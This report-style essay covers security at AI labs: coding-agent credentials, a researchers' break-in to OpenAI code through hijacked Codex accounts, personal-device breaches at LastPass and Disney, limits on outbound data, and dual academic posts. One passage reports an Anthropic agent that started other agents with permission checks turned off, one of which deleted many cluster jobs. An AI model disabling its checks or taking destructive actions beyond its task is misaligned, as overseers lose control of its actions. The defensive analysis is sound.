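A more reliable approach is to run the agent in a virtual machine or on a remote server, and to give it credentials of its own. Erik Avakian, an adviser at Info-Tech Research Group, told Plumb that security chiefs should start by asking which repositories the agent's credential lets it read and which it lets it change. An agent that only answers questions about code doesn't need permission to edit it. GitHub can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only for selected repositories. But it can't hide one folder in a repository from someone who can read the rest,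 so these limits help little in a monorepo like OpenAI's.

Moving the agent off the laptop protects the laptop but not the agent's credentials. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can run tasks in containers that OpenAI manages. In March 2026, researchers at Phantom Labs reported a critical flaw in Codex that could have exposed users' GitHub tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). The tokens were short-lived, so a thief would have had less time to use them.

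### How Hacktron reached OpenAI's code

The startup Hacktron got into OpenAI's monorepo through an employee's Codex account, so it did not need to run anything on the employee's laptop. The break-in took place in July 2026 and became public in September. According to Plumb, Hacktron's researchers first took control of OpenAI's community forum through a flaw in its software. A fault in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, without those people having to click on anything. One of these people was an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex to the company's code on GitHub.

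The researchers proposed one harmless change to the code as proof. They didn't read the source code or test how much further they could go, so the possible damage is unknown. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after they reported the problem, and the researchers received a $6,500 reward, according to Uko (2026), in *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*.

A correctly configured sign-in system would have prevented this takeover, and limiting the Codex connection to a few repositories would have reduced what the stolen account could reach. Putting the employee's laptop into lockdown, removing administrator rights or delaying new packages would not have stopped it. Before spending months tightening the software rules on researchers' laptops, a lab should list the online services they have connected to its code and remove the connections they no longer use.

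## Deciding on personal devices and cluster access from anywhere

A lab can let most researchers reach its cluster from home or a hotel, but it has little reason to let them do so from a computer it doesn't manage. Researchers often want both remote access and the use of their own devices, though most of their reasons support only remote access.

### Why researchers ask for both

Researchers have good reasons to need remote access to the cluster, but a company laptop is enough for all of them. A training run can last for weeks and fail at midnight, leaving expensive chips idle until someone finds the fault. Researchers travel to conferences and may need to run one more experiment before a talk. Some took the job on the understanding that they could live in another city.

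The reasons for using a personal device are mostly about comfort and privacy. Both lists are inferences from how the work is done. Someone who has spent years adjusting a computer to their habits will not want to start again on another, but the lab can buy the same model and let them set it up. Reluctance to carry two phones is harder to solve, because at midnight a researcher's own phone is beside the bed and the work laptop may be at the office.

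Researchers may also dislike how much an employer can see. In 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers that records keystrokes and clicks and takes occasional screenshots, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Such monitoring is a good reason to keep private messages off a work laptop, but it doesn't justify doing the lab's work on a personal one.

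### What the employer can see, patch and revoke

When an employer enrols a laptop, it installs management software and usually a cryptographic key that identifies the machine. The sign-in system can then check the key as well as the password, and refuse any machine that has missed its updates. The table describes typical arrangements, but products differ.

| | Managed laptop | Personal device with managed work apps | Personal computer with only a browser |
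|---|---|---|---|
| See | Installed programs, their versions, signs of malware | The system version and the work apps, but little else | The account, the network address and what the browser reports |
| Patch | Can install updates and remove unsafe programs | Can refuse access until the owner updates | Nothing |
| Revoke | Can bar the machine and erase it when it next connects | Can erase the work data | Can end the session and change passwords, but can't recover downloaded files |

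Browser-only access is the cheapest option for the employer and the easiest for staff, but the UK's NCSC warns that it leaves employers with no reliable technical way to prevent data loss. An attacker who controls the personal computer can read whatever the browser displays and copy the tokens that keep the user signed in.

### LastPass, 2022

The theft from LastPass, the password-manager company, required compromising two machines, one of them a company laptop. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, describes the sequence.

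1. In August 2022 an attacker took over a developer's company MacBook, used the developer's own successful sign-in to enter the development systems and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. These contained an encrypted key to a backup of the customer database.
2. On 12 August an attacker broke into a senior engineer's home desktop through an outdated copy of Plex, a program for streaming films, and installed software that recorded keystrokes.
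3. The recording captured the engineer's master password. A cookie stolen from the engineer, which marked a device as trusted, let the attacker skip the second factor.
4. The engineer's work vault held the two missing pieces, an access key for the storage service and the key that decrypted the one from the first step. Only four employees kept that decryption key in their vaults.
5. Between 19 August and 22 September the attacker copied the backup.

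The ICO could not establish whether one attacker or several were involved. The backup contained the e-mail addresses of about 1.6 million UK customers and the encrypted password vaults of 1.2 million. The ICO found no evidence that anyone had decrypted the vaults, although TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* reports that researchers have since linked a series of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts to the breach. The £1.2 million fine was less than half the £2.7 million the ICO had first proposed.

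LastPass let staff reach its internal network only from a company laptop, through a virtual private network and with a second factor. But they could open their work password vaults in a browser on any computer, and the vaults held keys to the company's most sensitive data. A lab with a similar rule should check whether it also covers the password manager, the chat service and the code host, since all three are usually websites.

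The ICO concluded that restricting vault access to company devices would have greatly reduced the risk but not removed it, since the first break-in was on a company laptop. It also found that the restriction would have been appropriate for the people who held the most sensitive credentials, even if LastPass had not applied it to everyone. LastPass later gave all employees company computers and phones and forbade work on personal devices without explicit approval, but it did not finish the rollout until the end of 2024, more than two years after the theft.

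### Disney, 2024

Ryan Kramer, the Disney attacker, posted a program on GitHub and elsewhere that claimed to generate AI art but gave him access to the user's computer, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer*. 404 Media identifies it as an extension for ComfyUI, a popular program for running image-generation models. Many AI researchers might try an extension like this at home.

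A Disney employee installed it on a personal computer in April or May 2024. Kramer got into an online account where the employee kept private and work passwords, and used one of them to open the employee's Slack account. In May, Kramer downloaded about 1.1 terabytes from thousands of Disney's Slack channels. In July, after the employee ignored threats, Kramer published it all. The files included more than 44 million messages, employees' passport numbers and unpublished revenue figures, according to Slashdot's *A Disney Worker Downloaded an AI Tool*. Slashdot also says the computer was compromised for five months, which doesn't fit the dates in the plea agreement.

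Futurism reports that Disney's investigators found nothing on the employee's work computer. The employee's password manager had no second factor. The theft could have succeeded even if the employee never worked on the home machine, because work passwords were accessible from it. A policy against working on personal devices would therefore not have been enough. Slack would also have had to block sign-ins from computers that Disney didn't manage.

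Both cases show how a personal computer can undermine security at a company that protects its own machines. Neither attack needed the kind of skill that RAND attributes only to states. We know about both cases because they went badly, so they don't show how often such thefts happen.

### How common personal devices are at AI labs

The clearest report of staff using personal computers at a leading AI company concerns Elon Musk's xAI. In July 2025, xAI told the "tutors" who train its chatbot Grok to install Hubstaff, a productivity tracker, even if they had no company computer. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company's Employees Under Surveillance*, based on Business Insider's reporting, adds that xAI later let employees delay the installation.

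This is good evidence that some of xAI's tutors worked on their own machines, but weak evidence about its researchers, because tutors write and grade answers and may have no access to code, clusters or weights. Hubstaff would also have done little to secure these machines or give xAI control over them, because it records what employees do but doesn't install updates or check for malware.

Thiergart's remark that weights sometimes sit on researchers' "own hardware" is more relevant, but it could refer to company laptops assigned to them. By contrast, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says that only approved devices managed by Anthropic can sign in to systems that contain model weights. That rule doesn't specify whether staff may read e-mail or research documents on a personal phone.

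Anthropic's August 2026 report lists the same ten controls, but the company redacted caveats on six of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the rule on managed devices is one of the six.

### Four ways to reach a failed run at midnight

Suppose a run on 1,000 GPUs stops at midnight and needs a person to fix it. At the earlier assumed prices of $2.50 per GPU-hour and $500 per hour of a researcher's time, each minute costs about $50. The times in the table and the rate of 20 such failures a week across the lab are also assumptions.

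| Way in | What the researcher does | Cost of one failure | Extra cost a year | Who can still get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any device, with a password and second factor | Picks up the nearest device and fixes the fault in 2 minutes | $100 | None | Anyone who controls that device or steals its signed-in session |
| Managed devices only | Fetches the work laptop and connects; 5 minutes | $250 | $156,000 | Someone who controls the work laptop |
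| Remote desktop from a managed laptop | Also opens a desktop that runs on the lab's servers; 8 minutes | $400 | $312,000 | The same person, who must now work through the screen |
| On site only | Drives 45 minutes, spends 5 on the fault and drives home | $2,900 | $2.9 million | An insider, or someone who enters the building |

For a theft that would cost the lab $1 billion, requiring managed devices pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by about 0.016 percentage points. Given the LastPass and Disney breaches, a reduction that small seems easy to achieve. Requiring on-site work would have to cut the chance by 0.29 points to pay for itself, which is plausible for systems that hold the weights but much less so for an ordinary experiment.

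Most of the cost of requiring a managed laptop comes from nights when the researcher can't reach it. If that happens one night in ten and the run then waits eight hours for morning, the idle chips cost an average of $2,000 per failure, more than 13 times as much as the three extra minutes of sign-in.

The lab can avoid most of that trouble by letting researchers control a job remotely without giving them access to its contents. A simple page that opens on a phone could show whether the run is still going and its last few error messages, with a button to restart it from the last saved state. An attacker who got in could waste chip time but could not copy code or weights. The researcher would need the laptop only when a restart failed, and many faults would not need anyone's attention if the training software restarted by itself.

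A coding agent could watch the run overnight instead, but it needs equally narrow permissions and should be able to restart only one named run. According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

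A remote desktop keeps the files on the lab's servers and sends the researcher only a picture of the screen. This makes bulk copying much harder if the lab also turns off file transfer and the shared clipboard. A personal computer is still unsafe, because malware on it can record the password, capture the screen and type commands once the researcher has signed in. This is presumably why RAND's 2026 rule against personal devices covers remote desktops too. Slow connections also make a remote desktop tiresome for a full day's programming, though bearable for a few minutes of reading a log.

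On-site access suits only a few systems, because researchers cannot train a model without putting its weights on machines they can use. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) makes this point and says attackers could get in through researchers' credentials. OpenAI preferred what it called flexible isolation, in which AI systems run cut off from the internet and staff manage them through a carefully designed separate network. Anthropic does restrict where people can use Claude Gov, its model for national-security work. Users must have a security clearance and work from accredited networks, but they are using a finished model and don't have to fix a failing training run.

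At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. Someone who needs the weights at midnight may therefore have to wake a colleague. A lab that copies this rule needs an approver on call overnight, or it will soon face requests for an exception.

### Why a limit on outgoing data protects weights

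Anthropic limits how much data may leave the systems that hold its weights, as RAND recommends. It announced the limit in May 2025 and described it as more unusual than its other controls. The limit is meant to make the weights hard to steal because they are so large. Researchers send commands and read logs, which involve little data, so a large, steady outflow looks suspicious and the lab can cut it off.

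With outbound traffic limited to 10 megabits a second (an invented figure, since Anthropic has not published its own), a one-terabyte set of weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take 800,000 seconds to transfer out, a little over nine days. The same limit gives almost no protection to much smaller files.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| A password or access key | 1 kilobyte | Less than a thousandth of a second |
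| A research memo | 1 megabyte | 0.8 seconds |
| A code repository | 1 gigabyte | 13 minutes |
| The weights, compressed to a quarter of their size | 250 gigabytes | 2.3 days |
| The weights | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days |
| A larger model's weights | 3 terabytes | 28 days |

A new training method may fit in a memo, so this control doesn't replace the ones on researchers' laptops if a lab worries more about losing its ideas than its weights.

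The nine days a thief would need to copy a terabyte help only if somebody notices in time. At LastPass, the first automatic alert about the second break-in came on 15 October 2022, but it didn't reach the company's security team for 18 days because of confusion over who should handle it. At 10 megabits a second, a thief could copy 1.9 terabytes in that time. The limit also has to apply to all outgoing traffic together. If each connection had its own allowance, a thief with 50 connections could copy a terabyte in under four and a half hours.

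Over 30 days, the limit in the example would let out about 3.2 terabytes, more than 3,000 times the gigabyte per person per month that RAND suggests. In 2025 Anthropic called its controls preliminary and expected to tighten them until it was very hard to steal the weights undetected. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed only that the limits make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect.

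The researcher with the failed run would barely notice the limit, because a thousand lines of log come to perhaps 100 kilobytes and take less than a tenth of a second to transfer. The limit would hinder anyone trying to download a saved model to a laptop, which the lab wants to prevent. But a remote desktop that streams images at two megabits a second would use up RAND's monthly gigabyte in 67 minutes. The lab would have to count that stream separately and watch it for abuse, or have researchers read their logs over a plain text connection.

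Most of the work falls on the people who run the network. Before they can limit outbound traffic, they have to find out what legitimately leaves the network and why. Denying outbound connections by default, as OpenAI has done, requires the same work. Anthropic found that this work also improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. It sees the limits as preparation for cutting the weights off from other networks altogether, if that becomes necessary.

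The limit protects only data that leaves through the lab's own network. The 1.1 terabytes that Kramer took from Disney, a plausible size for a set of weights, came from Slack, which hosts its customers' messages on its own systems. A limit at the edge of Disney's network would probably not have slowed that download. Labs that keep research discussions on outside services have to rely on those services to notice an unusual download.

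### Travel and loan laptops

A laptop is easier to steal in a hotel than in an office, and border officials in some countries may demand to search it. Anthropic lists the theft of employees' devices among the attacks it plans for. It also rejects operations on its most sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, so that a thief can't use a stolen token on their own computer. A travelling researcher would presumably have to connect through the company's network first, and might be unable to do some work.

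None of the leading labs appears to have published its travel rules. A lab aiming for the fourth level of RAND's 2026 benchmarks can't let researchers work on protected ideas from a conference hotel, but a lab aiming lower has more choice. It could let them take their usual managed laptop to most places and lend them another for destinations where it expects searches or targeted theft.

The loan laptop should hold no code or saved passwords, and the researcher should use it with temporary credentials that give access only to what the trip requires. The IT team cancels those credentials and erases the laptop after the trip. A remote desktop works well because it keeps almost everything off the laptop, which could be seized at a border.

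Lending laptops for travel costs the lab more in researchers' time than in hardware. If 500 researchers each make three trips a year, need a loan laptop on one trip in five, and spend an hour on each loan, the lab loses 300 hours a year, worth $150,000. Fifty laptops at $3,000 each, replaced every three years, cost $50,000 a year. The lab can reduce the lost time by having the IT team install the usual tools before the researcher collects the laptop.

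Phones need the same treatment. A researcher might leave the work laptop at home but still carry a personal phone signed in to the lab's chat service and password manager, which give access to much of what a thief would want.

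## Deciding on researchers who also hold university posts

A lab can usually let a researcher keep a university post if it intends to publish the research they do for it. Someone who works with model weights or secret training methods should take leave from the university first. A managed laptop solves only part of the problem, because the university has machines, accounts and rules of its own, and much of what the researcher knows isn't on a computer.

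### How a dual appointment works

A dual appointment takes up much more of a professor's time than traditional consulting, which takes about one day a week. The Computing Research Association's *Computing Research News* (2025) gives 80/20 and 50/50 as example splits of a professor's time between the two employers. The university keeps a professor it might otherwise lose, and the company gains expertise and a way to meet promising students.

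The computer science school at the University of Washington has unusually detailed terms. According to the University of Washington's *2022 Self Study* (2022), professors can take 80–100% leave for four years, 50% for six years or 33% permanently, and still keep a full tenure-track position. The school approves each leave for one year at a time. In January 2024, 19 of its 75 tenure-track professors also worked for companies such as Google Cloud, Meta and NVIDIA, according to UIDP's *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024). (UIDP is a membership organisation for universities and companies that work together.)

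A professor's choice of computer can affect who owns the results. Under UIDP's *Sample Waiver Letter* (2021), the university gives up any claim to what the professor creates while working at the company or using the company's resources, and the company does the same for university work. If a professor writes company code on a university workstation, both waivers arguably apply, and the employers could dispute who owns the code. Purdue University also asks whether graduate students helped and whether the inventor was on leave.

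The professor should therefore do company work only on the company's laptop, and keep teaching, grant applications and students' papers on the university's. A paper that both employers have agreed to publish can go in a repository with no connection to the company's main code.

Much of the harm from these arrangements may fall on students. The University of Washington's self-study calls the number of professors on leave the greatest issue affecting graduate students' success over the previous decade. Some students got too little advice, and conflicts of interest occasionally arose between professors and the students they advised. The school now assigns an additional faculty adviser to students who work with a jointly employed professor at the company.

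### From Facebook's open labs to leaves of absence

Companies were hiring AI academics in large numbers by 2015, when Uber took much of Carnegie Mellon's robotics lab. Facebook offered dual appointments as a less damaging alternative. In a July announcement, Facebook (2018) named researchers who split their time between the company and universities such as New York University, McGill and Georgia Tech. It argued that they could keep teaching, advising students and publishing regularly, much as professors of medicine and law also practise their professions. It also promised millions of dollars to the schools it had hired from.

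Critics thought the arrangement still drained the universities. Ben Recht, a Berkeley professor, and two other computer scientists argued that it harmed students and held back research, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, spent 80% of his time at the company. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, suggested a 50/50 split instead. Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington called companies' recruitment of top professors a tragedy of the commons, because it reduced the supply of new experts that everyone depended on. By 2024 Lazowska was arguing that "having half a faculty member is better than having zero" in defense of his own school's joint posts.

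Facebook's argument depended on its researchers choosing their own topics and publishing the results, so it is much weaker for a lab that keeps its best methods secret. Princeton University's *Industry's Influence on Academia* (2020), a set of meeting notes, lists open research as a requirement for a dual post, so secret work on training methods would presumably not qualify.

The professors whom AI labs hired in 2026 seem more likely to be on leave than to split their time between lab and university, but the evidence is thin. Chad Jones, a Stanford economist, joined Anthropic's research institute while on leave, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind on academic leave in March. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford joined Meta's Superintelligence Lab in July, but it was unclear whether Koyejo would still teach, according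 to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which draws on The Information's coverage. LeCun, the best-known researcher to hold both a lab job and a university post, left Meta in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025).

The Atlantic counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). That count includes people who have resigned from their universities, so it doesn't show how many still hold both jobs.

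### How secrets could reach the university

A researcher with a university post works on two networks, one run by the company and the other by the university. The company has no more control over a university workstation than over a researcher's home computer, and university administrators may be able to read the workstation's files. Using a company laptop on campus can also conflict with university rules. Fordham University's *Dual Homed Network Policy* forbids devices that use its IT resources from joining a second network at the same time without written approval. Read strictly, this could cover a laptop that connects to the company through a virtual private network from a campus office.

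Accounts can connect the two jobs even when the computers are separate. Many researchers use one GitHub account for everything, so a thief who steals a signed-in session from a university machine may also be able to open company repositories. A browser that syncs passwords can copy the company's credentials onto the university's computer, which would create the same weakness that exposed Disney. A shared calendar reveals less but may still show project names and who is meeting whom.

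Company documents in a university mailbox also carry a legal risk, because state universities are subject to public-records laws. Many of these laws exempt trade secrets, but the company would have to rely on the university to notice them and claim the exemption. UIDP (2020) lists freedom of information among the matters a joint-employment agreement should settle.

The hardest leak to prevent happens through conversation rather than files. A student might propose an experiment that the professor knows the company has already tried, at great expense and without success. Advising the student to drop the idea reveals the result, but the student will waste months if the professor lets them continue. Questions from visitors and collaborators can put the professor in the same position.

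Pay may strain loyalties further. Samsa (2020) proposed that institutions should be concerned when outside work takes so much time or pays so much that it could create a dual loyalty. 爱范儿 reports that the top 1% of AI researchers earn about $1.94 million a year in industry and $392,000 at universities. At those rates, a professor who split their time evenly between a company and a university would earn about five times as much from the company, and so would seem to have more reason to neglect students than to betray the company.

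All these risks are inferred from how the two jobs work. None of the works on dual appointments named above describes a theft from an AI lab through such a post. In the nearest well-known case, US prosecutors in 2024 charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working with two technology companies in China. Both employers know about a dual appointment, however, so the lab can set conditions for it.

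### What professors must disclose

US research-security rules apply to people who seek federal research money, so a dual appointee may have to disclose more than a full-time colleague at the lab. The National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense require senior researchers on an application to list all their positions, domestic and foreign, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Policy Relating to Copyrights and Commitment of Effort for Faculty*. An unpaid post at a foreign university counts, and the researcher must also report any lab space, materials or staff that come with it.

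A presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, required agencies to make these disclosures more uniform. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 barred people in "malign" foreign talent programmes from receiving federal research funding. These programmes are typically backed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and require researchers, for example, to hide the arrangement or hand over research without permission.

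Universities often ask for more. The University of Missouri-Kansas City requires staff to report even honorary appointments elsewhere. The University of Washington's *CBE Guidance* (2026) requires academics to get approval before starting paid outside work.

These duties can conflict with a company's confidentiality agreement. Naming the employer and the hours worked rarely reveals a secret, but a funder may also want to know about other projects and resources. If an AI lab gives a professor free GPU time for university research, for instance, the professor may have to report it. The lab should agree in advance on a description that is accurate and leaves out technical details. It can't ask the professor to omit the job, because a false disclosure to a federal agency can be a crime.

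The lab may never see these forms, since they go to the university and the funder. It can't judge the risk of a connection it doesn't know about, so it should ask every dual appointee for the same list of positions and update it each year. A foreign honorary post on the list isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

### How national laboratories share staff

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories have shared scientists with universities for decades. Typically one institution remains the main employer, the other pays for an agreed share of the person's time, and a written agreement covers inventions. Many scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory are also professors at the University of California, Berkeley. The lab does no classified research, so these professors can discuss most of their work on campus.

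At laboratories that design nuclear weapons, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, a professor needs a security clearance to do classified work and must do it in approved areas and on separate networks. The same person can still do open research with a university. To prevent divided loyalties, the US Department of Energy has since 2019 barred laboratory staff from talent programmes run by governments it considers a risk.

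An AI lab could copy this approach by deciding which information it must protect before deciding who may hold two posts. But it would be less able to enforce its rules, because a company relies mainly on contracts and trade-secret law, while the government can investigate people's backgrounds before granting clearances and prosecute them for disclosing classified information. Many AI labs also keep less of their information separate to begin with, as staff complaints about OpenAI's shared code suggest.

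### Choosing among four arrangements

The entries below are inferences from how the posts work.

| Arrangement | Strongest case for it | What it costs the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Separate devices and accounts | Cheap, quick to set up, and the professor keeps both jobs | Ideas can still leak through conversation |
| Access only to work meant for publication | A leak reveals little that the lab would not soon release | The professor can't help with the most valuable systems |
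| Leave of absence | The professor has one active job and a guaranteed way back | Less contact with students; the professor may take secrets back to campus |
| No dual posts | One rule for everyone, and no second employer to deal with | Recruits who won't give up tenure |

Every dual appointee needs separate devices and accounts, whatever else the lab decides. A second laptop costs little. Limiting access takes more work, because someone has to move the publishable project out of the main repository and keep it separate. This is worth doing for a group of professors, but perhaps not for one person who works a day a week.

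Professors on leave can reasonably be given wider access, but they still differ from ordinary employees because most will presumably keep a university e-mail account and advise a few students. The lab should ask them to hand over students whose topics overlap with secret work to other advisers, and should agree with them on what they may discuss after returning. Many may never go back. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor whom 张 quotes, expects most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay in industry. According to 爱范儿, a 2026 working paper that followed about 42,000 US AI researchers found that about 70% of those who moved to companies were still there after five years.

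A ban on dual posts would reduce the lab's research time if too few people chose the lab over the university. Suppose 20 professors each spend half their time at the lab, and the lab makes them pick one employer. If ten choose the lab and work there full-time, its total research hours stay the same. If only five do, the total falls by half. If the professors had each been spending 80% of their time at the lab, 16 would have to choose it to keep the total the same. The 70% figure can't be used to predict how many would, because it covers people who had already moved to a company.

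A lab would lose more than a professor's hours. A tenured professor can resign from the lab and still have a salary, which may make it easier to object to a bad decision or report an inconvenient result. But the company's money can weaken that independence. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that some industry observers worry corporate backing distorts how researchers approach their work. A ban may also lead more professors to leave universities altogether. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

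The best rule for most labs is to allow dual posts for publishable research and require full leave for work on secret methods. The few people who can copy the weights should have no active university duties. A professor's projects can change within months, so the lab should review their access whenever they change teams and when the university renews their leave.

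## Checking the claim that strict controls push staff to unapproved tools

Strict security controls lead some people to work around them, but published research doesn't show that the controls usually leave an organisation less secure. Anyone judging a request for an exception should distinguish the claim that strict controls cause some shadow IT (tools, accounts or devices that staff use for work without the employer's approval) from the stronger claim that the workarounds add more risk than the controls remove. *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* (Goyal, 2026), an opinion piece, makes the stronger claim in its headline.

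If only the weak claim is true, a lab should make its controls easier to work with. A lab has a security reason to drop a control only if the strong claim is true of that control.

### How many workarounds cancel a control

Suppose, as in the earlier costing example, that each of a lab's 500 laptops has a 0.01% chance a year of leading to the theft of the model weights. A new control halves this to 0.005%, but some researchers respond by moving their work to a home computer, where the chance is 0.03%. (All these figures are invented.) If *w* is the share of researchers who move, the average chance per researcher becomes:

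*w* × 0.03% + (1 − *w*) × 0.005%

This exceeds the original 0.01% only if *w* is more than 20%. If 10% of researchers move, the weak claim is true and the strong claim is false, because the lab's total risk still falls from about 5% a year to about 3.75%. But if the chance on a home computer is 0.1%, the control raises the lab's total risk once more than about 5% of researchers move.

To test the strong claim, a lab needs to know how many people a control drives to unapproved tools, how much riskier those tools are, and how much the control helps everyone else. Most of the research covers only why people work around controls and, sometimes, how many do.

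### Passwords and the compliance budget

An early version of the strong claim comes from research on passwords. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) draws on 139 replies to an online questionnaire, about half of them from one technology company, and on interviews with 30 people at that company and a construction firm. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down, and the true share could be higher because the other half left the question blank. When staff had to change their passwords, they often chose simpler ones or added a new number to the old one. Adams and Sasse concluded that compulsory changes reduce the overall security of an organisation's passwords.

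That is the strong claim, made only about compulsory password changes. Adams and Sasse inferred it from how people handled their passwords and did not compare break-ins with and without the changes. They also found that burden was not the only influence on behaviour. At the construction firm, where security was weak and the threats were obvious, staff took very good care of their own passwords.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) offered a more general explanation in *The Compliance Budget*, after interviewing 17 employees of two large companies. In their account, employees weigh the burden a rule puts on them against what they and the company gain from it, and put only a limited amount of effort into complying. That limited effort is the compliance budget that Herley mentioned in his case against burdensome advice. The researchers wanted companies to manage it as they would money, because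 it can limit how well security measures work.

If staff have no effort left for a fifth security rule, the rule achieves nothing, but it makes the company less secure only if it leads them to neglect one of the first four. Seventeen interviews can make this mechanism plausible, but a lab can't use them to determine how much effort its researchers will put into following rules or which rule they would drop first.

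Small tasks can use up the budget quickly. CyBOK's *Human Factors* (2021), part of a reference work on cyber-security, gives the example of an employee who forgets a password on holiday and waits 20 minutes for the help desk to reset it. Some people get so tired of unlocking their screens that they install software to jiggle the mouse and keep the computer awake. The chapter recommends measuring how long a security task takes, and what it interrupts, before introducing it.

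### What staff at a multinational did instead

In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) both counted and explained workarounds. They analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational in the United States and Britain. The employees had volunteered through a company newsletter and received about $40 each.

| What participants described | Number out of 118 |
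|---|---|
| Security blocked their main task | 53 |
| Security slowed their main task | 47 |
| They responded to a block with a practice outside the rules | 43 |
| Slow IT support made them find their own solution | 38 |
| They wrote down passwords for accounts they rarely used | 37 |
| Staff used a colleague's account while waiting for their own access | 13 |
| They kept local copies of files because the remote connection was poor | 12 |

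One participant described a colleague who used other people's logins for about four months, until getting access to the team's systems just before leaving. Another had learned to ask senders to change a file's extension to get it past the company's filter.

All 118 participants understood that they handled sensitive information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. The researchers use the term "shadow security" for the measures that staff devise when the official ones don't suit their work. These measures can be less secure than staff think. One participant copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, apparently unaware that someone might recover them.

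These interviews are good evidence for the weak claim, although people with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer. They are poor evidence for the strong claim because the researchers did not measure how often staff broke the rules before the controls existed, or how many attacks the controls stopped. They also concede that "hard" technical controls may prevent workarounds while causing resentment. Many of the controls on an AI researcher's laptop are hard controls. An allowlist, unlike a rule against writing passwords down, doesn't depend on staff obeying it, but staff can still use another computer.

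One participant carried two company laptops, a locked one for daily work and an unlocked one for installing software. Microsoft uses a similar arrangement, and a lab might adopt one for people with access to the weights. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that someone who tires of carrying two machines may travel with the less restricted one and do everything on it. A lab can guard against this by blocking all access to the weights from the less restricted machine.

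### Workarounds in hospitals

Researchers have watched hospital staff work around controls, so they don't have to rely on what staff admit. In *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues combined interviews with observation of clinicians and found workarounds so common that they often went unnoticed. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* describes a study of two small Swedish hospitals, where someone had written a password on a consultation-room wall and staff left the patient-registration system signed in for everyone to use.

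Interviews alone may miss many workarounds. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a study of a Dutch hospital, most interviewees denied sharing their login details, but five members of the support team said it happened. The interviewees also doubted that sharing logins did more good than harm. Evidently, people can work around a rule even if they don't think the hospital would be better off without it.

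The best count of workarounds comes from hospitals where nurses scan bar codes to check that they are giving the right drug to the right patient. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, studied 272 nurses at four Dutch hospitals. Observers saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 drug administrations (62.7%), according to a later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*.

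Even a rate that high doesn't show that patients would be safer without bar codes. The scans in the other 37.3% may prevent many errors, and a nurse who skips one step may still follow the rest. The team's study plan, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues' *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (2017), went further than the interview studies by setting out to test whether workarounds are associated with more medication errors. That comparison can show that working around the system is dangerous, but to show that the system itself does harm, researchers would have to compare all errors on wards that use bar codes, including those involving workarounds, with errors on wards that don't.

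Hospital rates are probably higher than an AI lab should expect, because a nurse with a patient in pain has a more urgent reason to skip a check than a researcher with a delayed experiment.

### Unapproved AI tools

Surveys find that many employees use AI tools their employers haven't approved, but the surveys don't show that strict controls are the cause. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work, more often through free public tools (70%) than through tools from their employer (42%). About 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

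News reports from 2026 give higher figures, but two of them appear to rely on surveys by companies that sell workplace technology.

| Report | Finding | Company that the page is tagged with |
|---|---|---|
| Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* | 66% of office workers secretly use banned AI tools | PagerDuty |
| Hale (2026), in *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* | Two-thirds of workers use unapproved AI tools | None |
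| Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* | Half of workers use unapproved tools every month | Ricoh |

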